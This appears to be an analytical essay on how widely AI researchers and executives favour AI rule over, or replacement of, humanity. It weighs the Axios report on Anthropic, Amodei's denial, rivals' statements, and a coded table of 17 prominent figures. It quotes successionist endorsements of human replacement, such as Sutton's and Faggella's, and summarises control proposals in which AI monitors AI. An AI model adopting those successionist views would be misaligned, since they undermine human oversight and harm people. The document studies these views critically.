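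The sources may be excellent, but readers cannot judge them. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper that summarised the Axios story, describes them as familiar with internal discussions. That could mean a current Anthropic employee, a former one, or someone at a rival company who knows an Anthropic employee. Reporters have good reasons to protect people who would lose their jobs for talking, but anonymity means that nobody outside Axios can find out how many sources there were, how many colleagues each was describing, or whether they wanted to damage the company.

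The wording also changed as other outlets retold the story. Yeni Şafak made the claim narrower and stronger, reporting a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. A consensus among some employees means only that those employees agree with each other. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* weakened the claim, reporting that some employees believed humanity might eventually need to hand over certain decisions. The table shows how a coder who saw only one version would classify it.

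| Version | Who is said to hold the view | What they are said to think | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, quoted by Mowshowitz | It is common inside Anthropic | Humanity should surrender some decision-making power | Unclear: could be delegation or AI rule |
| Yeni Şafak | Some employees associated with Amodei | Humans will and should hand over authority | Probably forecast and preference for AI rule |
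| CIOL | Some employees | Humanity may eventually need to hand over certain decisions | Unclear outcome; closer to a forecast than a wish |
| Amodei's reply | Amodei himself | Humanity should "surrender human free will" | Preference for AI rule, which he denies |

Anyone who wants to cite the report should therefore go back to Axios's own sentence, which is also the vaguest of the four about the outcome. It could mean anything from Anthropic staff being willing to let AI choose which drug molecules to test, which would hardly be news, to their believing that AI should have the final say on war and law, which would be very big news.

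### What Anthropic and its staff replied

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Both statements may be true without contradicting the report, because they are about the chief executive and the model, while Axios's sources described the opinions of employees.

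Amodei answered the same day in a long post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He said he had written hundreds of pages of essays with the constant theme that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

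He pointed to his published work as proof. He said the section of *Machines of Loving Grace* on using AI to help citizens find common ground clearly implies that people should keep making political decisions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that AI laboratories might usurp power, and he said this warning also covers a laboratory that seizes power and gives it to an AI. He also said he had defended many unpopular views in public and would have defended this one if he believed it.

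Amodei complained that the article had confused governing people with automating tasks. He called his view of automation "mixed". He thought letting AI carry out larger tasks by itself would save many lives, but he gave four reasons for caution. If AI builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision, it may improve faster than people can control. Automation could cause serious job losses, so it may make sense to slow or stop some uses. People may be unable to trust an AI's research on making AI safe. And they may prefer to do some things themselves, even if a machine would do them better. He wanted society, governments, companies and individual consumers to share these choices, with no single decision-maker.

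This distinction is sensible, and it matches the one between delegation and AI rule. It gets difficult with his first example, building the next AI model. That is a task, but a company that automates all of it may have nobody who understands the result well enough to overrule it. Amodei said that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this without meaningful human supervision.

How much Amodei's denial should change a reader's mind depends on how likely he would be to deny the charge if it were true. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a certain chief executive privately favours AI rule. An executive who opposes it will always deny the charge. If one who favours it would also deny it 80% of the time, the denial lowers the reader's estimate only to about 17%. If the executive's habit of defending unpopular views means he would falsely deny it only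 30% of the time, the estimate falls to 7%. Amodei's remark that he would have said so in public therefore matters a good deal. Williams, who published an essay saying he did not believe the disavowal, evidently thinks a false denial is more likely.

Amodei also had a strong reason to deny the charge, whether or not it was true. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic was holding its initial public offering, the first sale of its shares on the stock market. That was only days before the Axios story. A report that the company planned to surrender human free will would have worried new shareholders.

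Amodei's years of earlier statements are better evidence than the denial, because he made them before anyone accused him. Mowshowitz compared the two and said that, as far as he "or Opus" knew, the denial fits everything Amodei has said in public. Opus is an Anthropic model, so it is not an ideal source for this check. The closest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz found was a slide from a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy. Amodei was not the speaker, and Mowshowitz doubted that the slide had gone through full corporate approval.

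According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, "denies and disavows" the silent consensus. The disavowal is evidence about Leike's own views, and he is the best witness to those. If he also denies that his colleagues share the idea, he is giving an impression, as Teslo did, probably based on many more conversations but with his employer's reputation at stake.

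The replies from Anthropic do little to support or weaken Axios's claim about ordinary employees, because a company whose chief executive and a senior researcher reject AI rule could still employ hundreds of people who favour it.

### What rival companies said

The executives who spoke in favour of human control lead companies that compete with Anthropic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in November that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and that it was important to advocate for this. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports an 18 November interview in which he warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He said that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing over control would be a "terrible idea", although they differed about the risks and safeguards.

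Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, posted on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wrote this after Anthropic had made a breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem and was getting a lot of attention.

Neither man named Anthropic in these remarks, but other people thought they were referring to it. The commentator Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that some of Altman's recent comments were thinly veiled criticism of Amodei. Mowshowitz thought that "top AI executives" in the Axios story was largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. That line is older than the dispute. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, who had contrasted the two companies months earlier: "Should a loving ensouled machine God watch over humanity? Vote Anthropic." He described a vote for OpenAI as a vote to trust humanity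 with the tools of its own progress.

Achiam also argued that Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic wrote to set out how the model should behave, contains many agreeable choices that might together give Claude huge authority to make ethical decisions about people, including whom to grant power to. Anyone can check that by reading the document. They would learn something about Claude and the people who wrote its rules, but not how many of Anthropic's staff would like an AI to govern them.

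Amodei replied to his rivals that their products automate as much as Anthropic's. He accused some chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat slogans about human control without changing what they sell. He has an interest in saying so, but customers can compare the products. According to Yeni Şafak's summary, rivals have another motive, because they worry privately that talk of ceding control will increase the political backlash against all of them.

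OpenAI then published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on 30 November. The proposal argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improve. OpenAI thinks the limits are needed because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and says it will publish its own figures although they are commercially sensitive.

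Publishing those figures would require some sacrifice from OpenAI, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a remark in an interview. The company's statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control requires no sacrifice until the company has to choose. A cap would also restrain the leading company first, and Axios reports that many people think that is Anthropic. Altman may sincerely support a cap and also be glad that it would slow down his main competitor.

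Barak, who also works at OpenAI, makes a more informative case for human control, because he admits a problem that an employee who wanted only to make his company look good would have left out. In the plan that Mowshowitz summarises, people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and keep the aligned ones ahead of the misaligned ones. They could then keep every misaligned system too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this will not work on the current path, on which people soon lose control. It would need a cap on the pace of AI progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

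### Where the percentages come from

Several percentages circulate in this debate, and none of them comes from a count of AI researchers.

Critch's range of 1–10% was a guess at how large a minority of humanity would accept being replaced by machines. Readers sometimes mistake it for the share of AI researchers who are successionists. He has published other guesses about what will happen, which also don't measure how many of his colleagues would like those outcomes. He put the chance that people lose control of one of the first human-level AI systems, and die out as a result, at about 35%. He thought there was an additional 50% chance that they gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out that way.

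The claim that 5–10% of people in AI would find it acceptable for AI to supplant us seems to have no source. It appears in a reader's comment under a blog post, during an argument about whether it was strange for Musk to end his friendship with Page over such a question. One participant had said that most people he met at a big AI conference put the chance of doom before 2040 at a few per cent at most. Another later asked the others whether they weren't angry at "the 5-10% of people in AI development" who thought our replacement acceptable, but cited nothing to support the figure.

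The number may be a guess, or somebody may have misremembered a probability as a share of researchers. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the year and the wording. To establish that 5–10% of researchers held the view, somebody would have had to ask them about it. That share of the roughly 20,000 authors on AI Impacts' list would be 1,000 to 2,000 people.

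According to Williams, Teslo estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. That estimate has all the weaknesses of her three weeks of conversations. If a newspaper shortened it to "a third of AI researchers", it would be applying the estimate to a group many times larger than the one Teslo described.

Some writers use words in place of numbers, which is more honest but no more precise. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that "a large fraction" of people involved in AI development are utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, or lean heavily that way. It warns that they imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. "A large fraction" could mean 15% or 60%, and only some of those people would accept that risk. A utilitarian may doubt that machines can feel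 anything, or may think that risking eight billion lives is a poor way to maximise wellbeing.

### A room full of supporters

Samuel attended the "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, and her first-hand account is good evidence that people who hold the replacement view exist and are organised. The audience loudly applauded Faggella's talk about the flame of consciousness. Samuel later listened to people discuss the end of humanity over cocktails on a hotel balcony.

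But the organisers had selected the guests, who then chose to spend a day discussing which AI should replace us. Faggella knew how unusual they were. He told Carson, the former congressman who argued for keeping AI as a tool, more or less as a joke, that this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella wants the idea to spread and so has reason to make it sound popular, which is why this remark deserves more weight than a boast about growing support would.

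A view can be common in one audience even if very few people in the field hold it. If half of an audience of 100 hold the replacement view, that is 50 people. Even if all 50 were AI researchers, they would make up 0.25% of a field of 20,000. The audience could look the same if 20% of the field held the view and the rest of them did not attend.

Samuel could attend only if she agreed not to name anyone except the keynote speakers. People probably talked more freely as a result, but no other reporter can call the lab employees who were there and ask why they came.

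### Why testimony cannot give a share

One believable first-hand account is enough to show that a view exists, and the reports from 2025 and 2026 easily show this for both views. They also indicate roughly where to look. Ball and Teslo place talk of handover in AI safety circles, and Axios places it at Anthropic, which has close ties to them. These reports may not be independent, because the people in this debate read and quote one another, and three writers who have all heard the same gossip are hardly better evidence than one. Even so, a survey team with limited money would do well to include safety researchers and Anthropic employees.

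We can't work out from these reports what percentage of staff favour AI rule. If two companies each have 3,000 employees, and 2% favour AI rule at one and 40% at the other, the first has 60 believers and the second has 1,200. A reporter looking for four people who will describe the view as common among their colleagues could find them at both companies and write the same article about each. Even the 60 probably spend time together and sincerely think that everyone agrees with them. To tell the companies apart, the reporter would have to pick employees at random, including those who never talk to the press, and ask each of them the same question.

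## Checking what prominent people have said

Employees who talk to reporters often insist on anonymity, but famous people say a lot in public under their own names, so it should be fairly easy to find out what the most powerful people in AI think about replacing humanity. Most people who try start with known believers, such as Sutton and Page, and then look for others like them.

Collecting quotations from prominent people makes the view look common even when hardly anyone holds it. Suppose that three of 100 powerful people in AI hold the replacement view. Their opinion is startling, so each has a 90% chance of having been quoted on it in the press. Each of the other 97 has only a 10% chance, because they would just say that they want humanity to continue. Someone who collects the quotations will find about three believers and ten opponents, so believers will make up about 22% of the collection,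 roughly seven times their true share. The distortion is even greater if the collector searches only for believers.

Between June 2025 and February 2026, Sutton's views on the future of AI and humanity appeared in at least five talks and interviews. Page's side of a quarrel from about 2015 has appeared in a book, a newspaper essay and several reports of a trial. These sources concern only two men, but a reader who came across all of them could easily think that the idea had many powerful supporters.

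### Choosing the positions first

The remedy is to choose a list of positions before looking at anyone's opinions, and then to look up everyone who holds one. A reasonable list would contain:

- the winners of the 2018 and 2024 Turing Awards, the highest prize in computer science, which both went to AI researchers;
- the chief executive and chief scientist (or nearest equivalent) of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI;
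- anyone whose shares give them control of one of these companies, alone or with a co-founder.

That makes 17 people: five prizewinners, five chief executives, five chief scientists, and Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, who have long held most of the shareholder votes in its parent company. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are chief executives as well as controlling owners, but each counts once. People change jobs, so a research team should also choose a date on which to determine who holds each position.

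Other lists would be just as defensible. This one leaves out Chinese companies and winners of earlier Turing Awards. It also leaves out Alexandr Wang, who opposes a handover, because he is Meta's chief AI officer. The important thing is to choose the list before anyone knows how the choice will affect the result.

Each person then gets one code, however often they have spoken. Evidence is first-hand if it is the person's own words, whether they wrote them, said them on a recording or gave them to a reporter who quoted them. It is second-hand if somebody else describes what the person said or thinks. "Silent" should mean that a coder searched as thoroughly for this person as for everyone else and found nothing, which is weak evidence about the person's views. Until somebody has made that search, the lack of a statement is no evidence about their views, and the right code is "not checked".

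### Richard Sutton

Sutton is the best-documented case on the list. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about succession in September 2025, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. His argument had four steps. First, no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no agreement about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

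All four steps are predictions, so a person could accept every one and still be horrified by the outcome. Sutton went on to express his own attitude, encouraging people to think positively about succession and calling it one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He said that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people understand the machines they design and can therefore change them at will. He thought it was up to us whether to regard these machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

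Patel replied that kinship is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He wanted people to give AI good values, much as parents try to with children. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that people can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

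This qualification is hard to reconcile with Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable, because people could refuse a voluntary succession. Both could be true if everybody eventually agreed, or if he meant only that each person should be free to join the machines or stay as they are. In either case, we still wouldn't know what he thinks should happen if most people said no.

Sutton's public talks don't settle this either. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in Singapore at which he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" and said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control". According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he told a Canadian audience that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines that will in turn design new things.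 In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) again presented AI as the inevitable next big step for the universe, and wrote in the abstract that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". None of these reports says whether people will still exist in the future he celebrates, so a coder who had read only the talks would have to record the outcome as unclear.

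For his Wall Street Journal essay, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton replied, according to the extract on Slashdot. He said that most species go extinct eventually, and that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". The extract leaves out some words just before this last quotation, so anyone coding his response should read the full essay.

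This counts as acceptance of replacement, although it is conditional. Nearly everyone who holds the replacement view sets a similar condition, because they want a successor that is better than us. Excluding conditional answers would leave almost nobody to count. Reading his view as acceptance also fits what he told Jacobin about the light of consciousness going on without "meat humans". But his answer to Price is hard to reconcile with his wish for voluntary change, because people whom AI wiped out would not have volunteered. A stricter coder might therefore record his view as unclear.

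Critch's definition of successionism might not cover Sutton. It applies only to people who foresee human extinction within our lifetimes. Sutton told the audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create, and he has not predicted that they will kill anyone.

### Larry Page

Page's views are known from other people's accounts of what he said in private. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled a "passionate" argument in which Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to the Slashdot extract, Page thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that people should let the best minds win. The extract dates the conversation to 2017, but Landymore places it at Musk's birthday party in 2015. The 2017 date is probably a confusion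 with the book's publication year.

The other account is Musk's, from his April 2026 testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page told him that would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species.

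The two accounts agree that Page welcomed the rise of digital minds, but the passages that Price took from Tegmark's book don't mention human extinction. "Digital life" could include people who have uploaded their minds, and the best minds could win without anybody dying. The claim that Page would accept the end of humanity therefore depends on Musk's account. Reports of Musk's testimony also differ. CNN's *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) includes the "speciesist" remark but not the one about extinction. A coder who read only that report would learn that Page thought Musk valued humans too highly compared with AI, but not what Page wanted to happen.

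Musk was under oath, and lying would have been a crime. But he had a reason to make Page sound as alarming as possible, because his lawyers were arguing that he had founded OpenAI as a charity, and the quarrel was his explanation for doing so. The two men had also fallen out, and Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google. He was also recalling a conversation about 11 years old. Page may have said something like "that might be fine if the AIs were conscious and happier than us", which is closer to what Sutton said, and somebody who was angry at the time could easily remember it as "that would be fine", which is acceptance of replacement.

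Tegmark is the more independent witness, and he published his account years before the lawsuit. But he isn't neutral either, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI and has received money from Musk.

CNN asked Google for comment, but CNN's report includes no reply. A short statement from Page would be better evidence than any number of retellings. Until he makes one, the best code is probably "replacement view, second-hand", with a note that the remark dates from about 2015, because many people have changed their minds about AI since then.

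### Elon Musk

Musk is on the list because he founded and controls xAI. He has been comparing humanity to a bootloader for over a decade. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes two earlier posts. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that we are such a boot loader, but this time he made only the forecast and expressed no hope or regret.

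In October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Here he was judging the outcome as well as predicting it, so this is the first of the three posts that could express the replacement view.

On one reading, it does. A bootloader's only purpose is to start something else. If humanity succeeds when superintelligence reaches the stars, it succeeds whether or not any people survive. This reading fits how some critics already understood Musk. In February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

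On the other reading, Musk was making the best of a fate he had long feared, and he still expected people to survive. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported the post as a new version of his old warning and said he still had concerns about AI safety. The comparison doesn't imply extinction either. Arena points out that a computer does not necessarily delete the bootloader once the main system is running. The bootloader just stops doing anything, which is still a gloomy picture of the human future.

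His longer statements mostly support the second reading. In the February interview with Patel, he said that AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell Grok, xAI's model, not to forget to expand human consciousness. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". In his view, killing everyone would free resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would never find out what people might have become.

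Patel was unconvinced. He said that people want to understand the universe too, but they don't help chimpanzees expand their range. He also asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever else it could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that people have at least set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, and that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots anyway. In this argument, Musk gave reasons why an AI might decide to keep humans, but he didn't say how much he would mind if it decided otherwise.

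Musk was clearer in court in April. He said that AI "could also kill us all", according to Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, and that he wanted a future like *Star Trek* rather than *Terminator*. He compared AI to a very smart child whose parents cannot control it once it has grown up, but can teach it honesty and care for humanity. Sutton had also compared AI to a child, asking Price whether any parent would want a button to turn their child off. Sutton was questioning the wish to control AI, whereas Musk assumed that control would fail and put his hope in teaching AI good values.

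Musk is easier to classify on AI rule. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He said the closest thing to a good outcome was probably the society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where people live in great comfort and superintelligent machines run things. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, by July he expected people to lose meaningful control in about ten years, and said that since nobody can realistically stop the technology, it is better to keep building it and hope.

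Musk is predicting AI rule here and saying which version he thinks would be best. Like the laboratory employee whom Teslo met, he thinks people will not be able to keep governing themselves, so we don't know whether he would prefer human or AI rule if both were possible.

Musk's position on replacement is best coded as "unclear". His testimony was more explicit than the post and could justify counting him as an opponent. But the post came later, he praised an outcome in it without saying whether people survive, and his most detailed defence of humanity was that we are more interesting than rocks.

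### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Bengio is the clearest opponent on the list because he criticized Sutton and Page directly, telling Jacobin that they were "playing dice with humanity's future".

Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future must go the way they want, since other people want other things and will fight over it. But someone who builds a successor to humanity is also imposing a future on everybody else, and if it goes wrong, those harmed will include billions of people who never agreed to it. His objection therefore seems to count at least as strongly against forced succession as against attempts to prevent it.

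In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio also explained why he changed his mind about AI safety. He said he had known some of the arguments for years without taking them seriously. Then he saw from ChatGPT that the field was moving much faster than he had expected, and he began to think about his children and his grandchild, who might not "have a life in 10, 20 years". He now wants to build non-agentic AI, which doesn't pursue goals in the world.

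Some supporters of replacement would say that Bengio's love for his grandchild has biased his reasoning. According to Price, Lanier mentioned in the New Yorker a "crazy" idea going round AI conferences that having children makes people too loyal to their own species. But anyone who makes this objection assumes that an impartial person would give no special weight to people who already exist and want to go on living. That is the question in dispute, and not having children doesn't make anyone a better judge of it.

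The evidence about Hinton is weaker. Common Dreams reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, and that he recently warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Musk gave the same range in his July interview and went on building AI, so we can't infer Hinton's attitude from the estimate alone. His call for action is better evidence because, under the test described earlier, someone who asks lawmakers to prevent an outcome does not accept it.

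Even so, a person may want to stop AI from killing everyone next decade without objecting to AI peacefully replacing humanity in the distant future. Bengio's reply to Sutton and Page makes it unlikely that he holds this view. A news report of Hinton's warnings is enough to record him as an opponent, but his own statement about replacement would be better evidence.

Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both rejected handing control to AI. Coders should record this as opposition to AI rule, and look for statements about AI replacing people before recording either man as an opponent of that too. Most coders would be tempted to infer the second view from the first, because it would be strange to object to AI governing people and not mind AI replacing them.

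### People known for their ideas

Some of the people most closely associated with these views hold none of the positions on the list. Nick Land, a British philosopher, wrote in the 1990s that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer-chip company and posts online as Beff Jezos, helped to start effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In an early manifesto, the movement professed no particular loyalty to biological life.

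Neither remark is enough to code the man's view, though both are easy to quote as support for replacement. Land's sentence, taken alone, is only a forecast. Someone with no particular loyalty to biology may want people to upload themselves, which would be transformation rather than replacement. A coder would have to read much more of what each man has written, including anything recent, so for now the right code for both is "not checked".

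Faggella goes further, saying that the purpose of building advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. He also said, in a remark that Landymore took from Price's essay, that the home of all moral value until the end of the universe "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs". This is another forecast, but together with his campaign for a worthy successor it shows that he wants AI to take over from us in some sense. He could mean that AI should govern while people live on, or that it should carry on without them. He compares consciousness to a flame that AI could carry much further, which suggests that he would accept the second. Most coders would probably record him as holding the replacement view.

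Land, Verdon and Faggella should be listed separately because they are famous for their opinions about AI and humanity. Including them among the powerful would repeat the original mistake of choosing people for their opinions. If two of the 17 people in the chosen positions hold the replacement view, the share is 12%. Adding these three and counting them all as believers would raise the share to five out of 20, or 25%, without any chief executive, prizewinner or owner having changed their mind. The three may still have influenced people who do hold such positions, but showing this would require finding those people and asking where they got their ideas.

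### The count

The table gives the codes for the 17 positions. The codes cover only replacement, so a person who has spoken only about rule by AI still needs checking.

| Position | Holder | Statement | Date | Evidence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award, 2024 | Richard Sutton | The end of humanity "would be OK" if we were holding the universe back | Published October 2025 | First-hand | Holds the replacement view, with a condition |
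| Turing Award, 2024 | Andrew Barto | | | | Not checked |
| Turing Award, 2018 | Yoshua Bengio | Sutton and Page are "playing dice with humanity's future" | 2024 | First-hand | Opponent |
| Turing Award, 2018 | Geoffrey Hinton | Congress has "maybe a year" to act on AI | 2026 | Second-hand | Opponent |
| Turing Award, 2018 | Yann LeCun | | | | Not checked |
| Chief executive, OpenAI | Sam Altman | Rejects AI rule | November 2026 | First-hand | Not checked on replacement |
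| Chief executive, Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Rejects AI rule | November 2026 | First-hand | Not checked on replacement |
| Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | | | | Not checked |
| Chief executive and controlling owner, Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | | | | Not checked |
| Chief executive and controlling owner, xAI | Elon Musk | Superintelligence among the stars is "a great success condition" for humanity | October 2026 | First-hand | Unclear |
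| Controlling owner, Google | Larry Page | Human extinction would be fine if AI survived | About 2015; Musk testified in 2026 | Second-hand | Holds the replacement view |
| Controlling owner, Google | Sergey Brin | | | | Not checked |
| Chief scientists of the five laboratories | Five people | | | | Not checked |

Two of the 17 hold the replacement view, two oppose it, and the views of the other 13 are unknown. These counts depend on how strict the coder is.

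| Rule | Holders | Opponents | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Musk's post as support for replacement | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Count Musk as an opponent because of his testimony | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Treat Musk as unclear | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Also drop second-hand evidence (Page and Hinton) | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Also drop Sutton, because his answer was conditional | 0 | 1 | 16 |

A writer could therefore use this evidence to alarm people by naming three believers, including one of the founders of Google and the richest man in the world. Another could use it to reassure them by saying that none of the 17 has clearly and unconditionally endorsed the end of humanity in their own words.

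Two of the four powerful people whose views are known favour replacement, but that is a poor guide to the share among all 17. Sutton and Page are among the known cases because they are famous for this opinion, and Bengio is there partly because he answered them. The 13 people whose views nobody has checked are probably less likely to favour replacement, since such a statement from the head of a large laboratory would have had a good chance of making the news. But we can't be sure of that, and the true share among the 17 could be anything from 12% to 88%.

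Executives also have more reason than professors to keep such views private. A tenured professor can say that human DNA isn't sacred and keep his job, but a chief executive who said so would have to explain it to customers, employees and shareholders. A search of public statements will therefore miss more executives than professors who hold these views. To allow for this, a research team could send all 17 people the survey's forecast, acceptance and preference questions and publish the names of those who declined to answer.

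Most of them might well decline, but the team could reduce the uncertainty a good deal without their help, because the 12 unchecked people have presumably given hundreds of interviews. If a proper search found that six of the 12 clearly oppose replacement, the highest possible share would fall from 88% to 53%.

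## How a few people can shape a research field

Suppose a full search found that Sutton and Page hold the replacement view and the other 15 people on the list oppose it. How much that matters depends on what those two can do. Page and Brin can choose the directors of a company that employs thousands of researchers, though Page can't make those researchers agree with him. Sutton co-wrote the textbook from which many people in the field learned reinforcement learning.

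A powerful person can change what researchers believe, or only what they work on. Most of the evidence about eminent scientists concerns their influence on topics and methods. Any conclusion about values needs further support, which writers often leave out when they call people who favour AI over humanity "influential".

### Citations and prestige

Famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for the same work. The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in 1968 in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, after a verse in St Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have plenty. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that the better-known author of a joint paper gets too much of the credit, and that the same happens when a famous scientist and an obscure one have the same idea. Their accounts are credible because they were admitting to an unfair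 advantage.

Merton also suggested that other scientists are more likely to notice an idea if it comes from someone eminent. At the time, a chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and a familiar name is an easy way to choose what to read. His evidence for this part was weaker, because it showed that physicists with more prestigious prizes were better known to other physicists, but not what happened to any particular paper.

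Because of the Matthew effect, if Sutton and a doctoral student both say that succession to AI is inevitable, most of the field will hear only about Sutton. Some listeners will be persuaded and others appalled, and we can't tell from the Matthew effect how many of each to expect.

Citations have become more concentrated since Merton wrote. Nielsen and Andersen's *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021), a study of 4 million authors, found that the most-cited 1% of scientists increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one person has nearly all of them, rose from 0.65 to 0.70. For computer science, Lu, Bao and colleagues' *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports a rise from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, starting in 2017,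 when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The two teams calculated their coefficients differently, so it is safer to compare the trends than the values.

Citations are also concentrated within universities. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, studied eight universities, including Princeton and Cambridge, and found that about 65% of a university's citations typically went to 10% of its scientists. They excluded scientists with fewer than 500 citations, so the real concentration is higher.

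These figures show that attention is scarce and a few people get most of it. But scientists mostly cite papers for their technical content. Frahm and Shepelyansky also counted the citations of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. He has nearly 500,000, and 54% of them go to the top 1% of his articles, about seven papers. His best-known papers are about neural networks, so citing one doesn't show whether someone shares his opinions on the future of humanity.

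Prestige can also give researchers control over what others publish. Several AI conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more papers. Lu and colleagues simulated the effect on 100 scientists, five of whom submitted about 20 papers each per round while the other 95 submitted about two each. The five did 5% of the reviewing when everyone reviewed equally, and about 34% under the strongest version of the rule. Because the simulated reviewers favoured work that resembled their own, accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the prolific few. The simulation shows only that this could happen, and the researchers don't claim more. A taste for certain topics is also very different from a wish for humanity to be replaced, which would rarely be relevant to reviewing a technical paper.

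### Hiring and training

A professor chooses doctoral students, and a laboratory head chooses staff. Both could favour people who share their views, but the effect is small. Suppose that 3% of applicants hold the replacement view, and that a manager who also holds it is twice as likely to hire them as other applicants. Among 50 new staff, about three would hold the view, instead of the one or two expected without this preference. Coding interviews seldom cover human extinction, so the manager would also need another way to find out what applicants think about it.

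Applicants can sort themselves much more effectively. Suppose 20% of safety researchers want AI to rule, and they are three times as likely as the others to apply to a particular company because they like what they have heard about it. They will make up 43% of the safety researchers who apply, even if nobody at the company ever asks about their views. If Axios's sources are right about Anthropic, this could be part of the explanation, even if no leader there changed anyone's mind.

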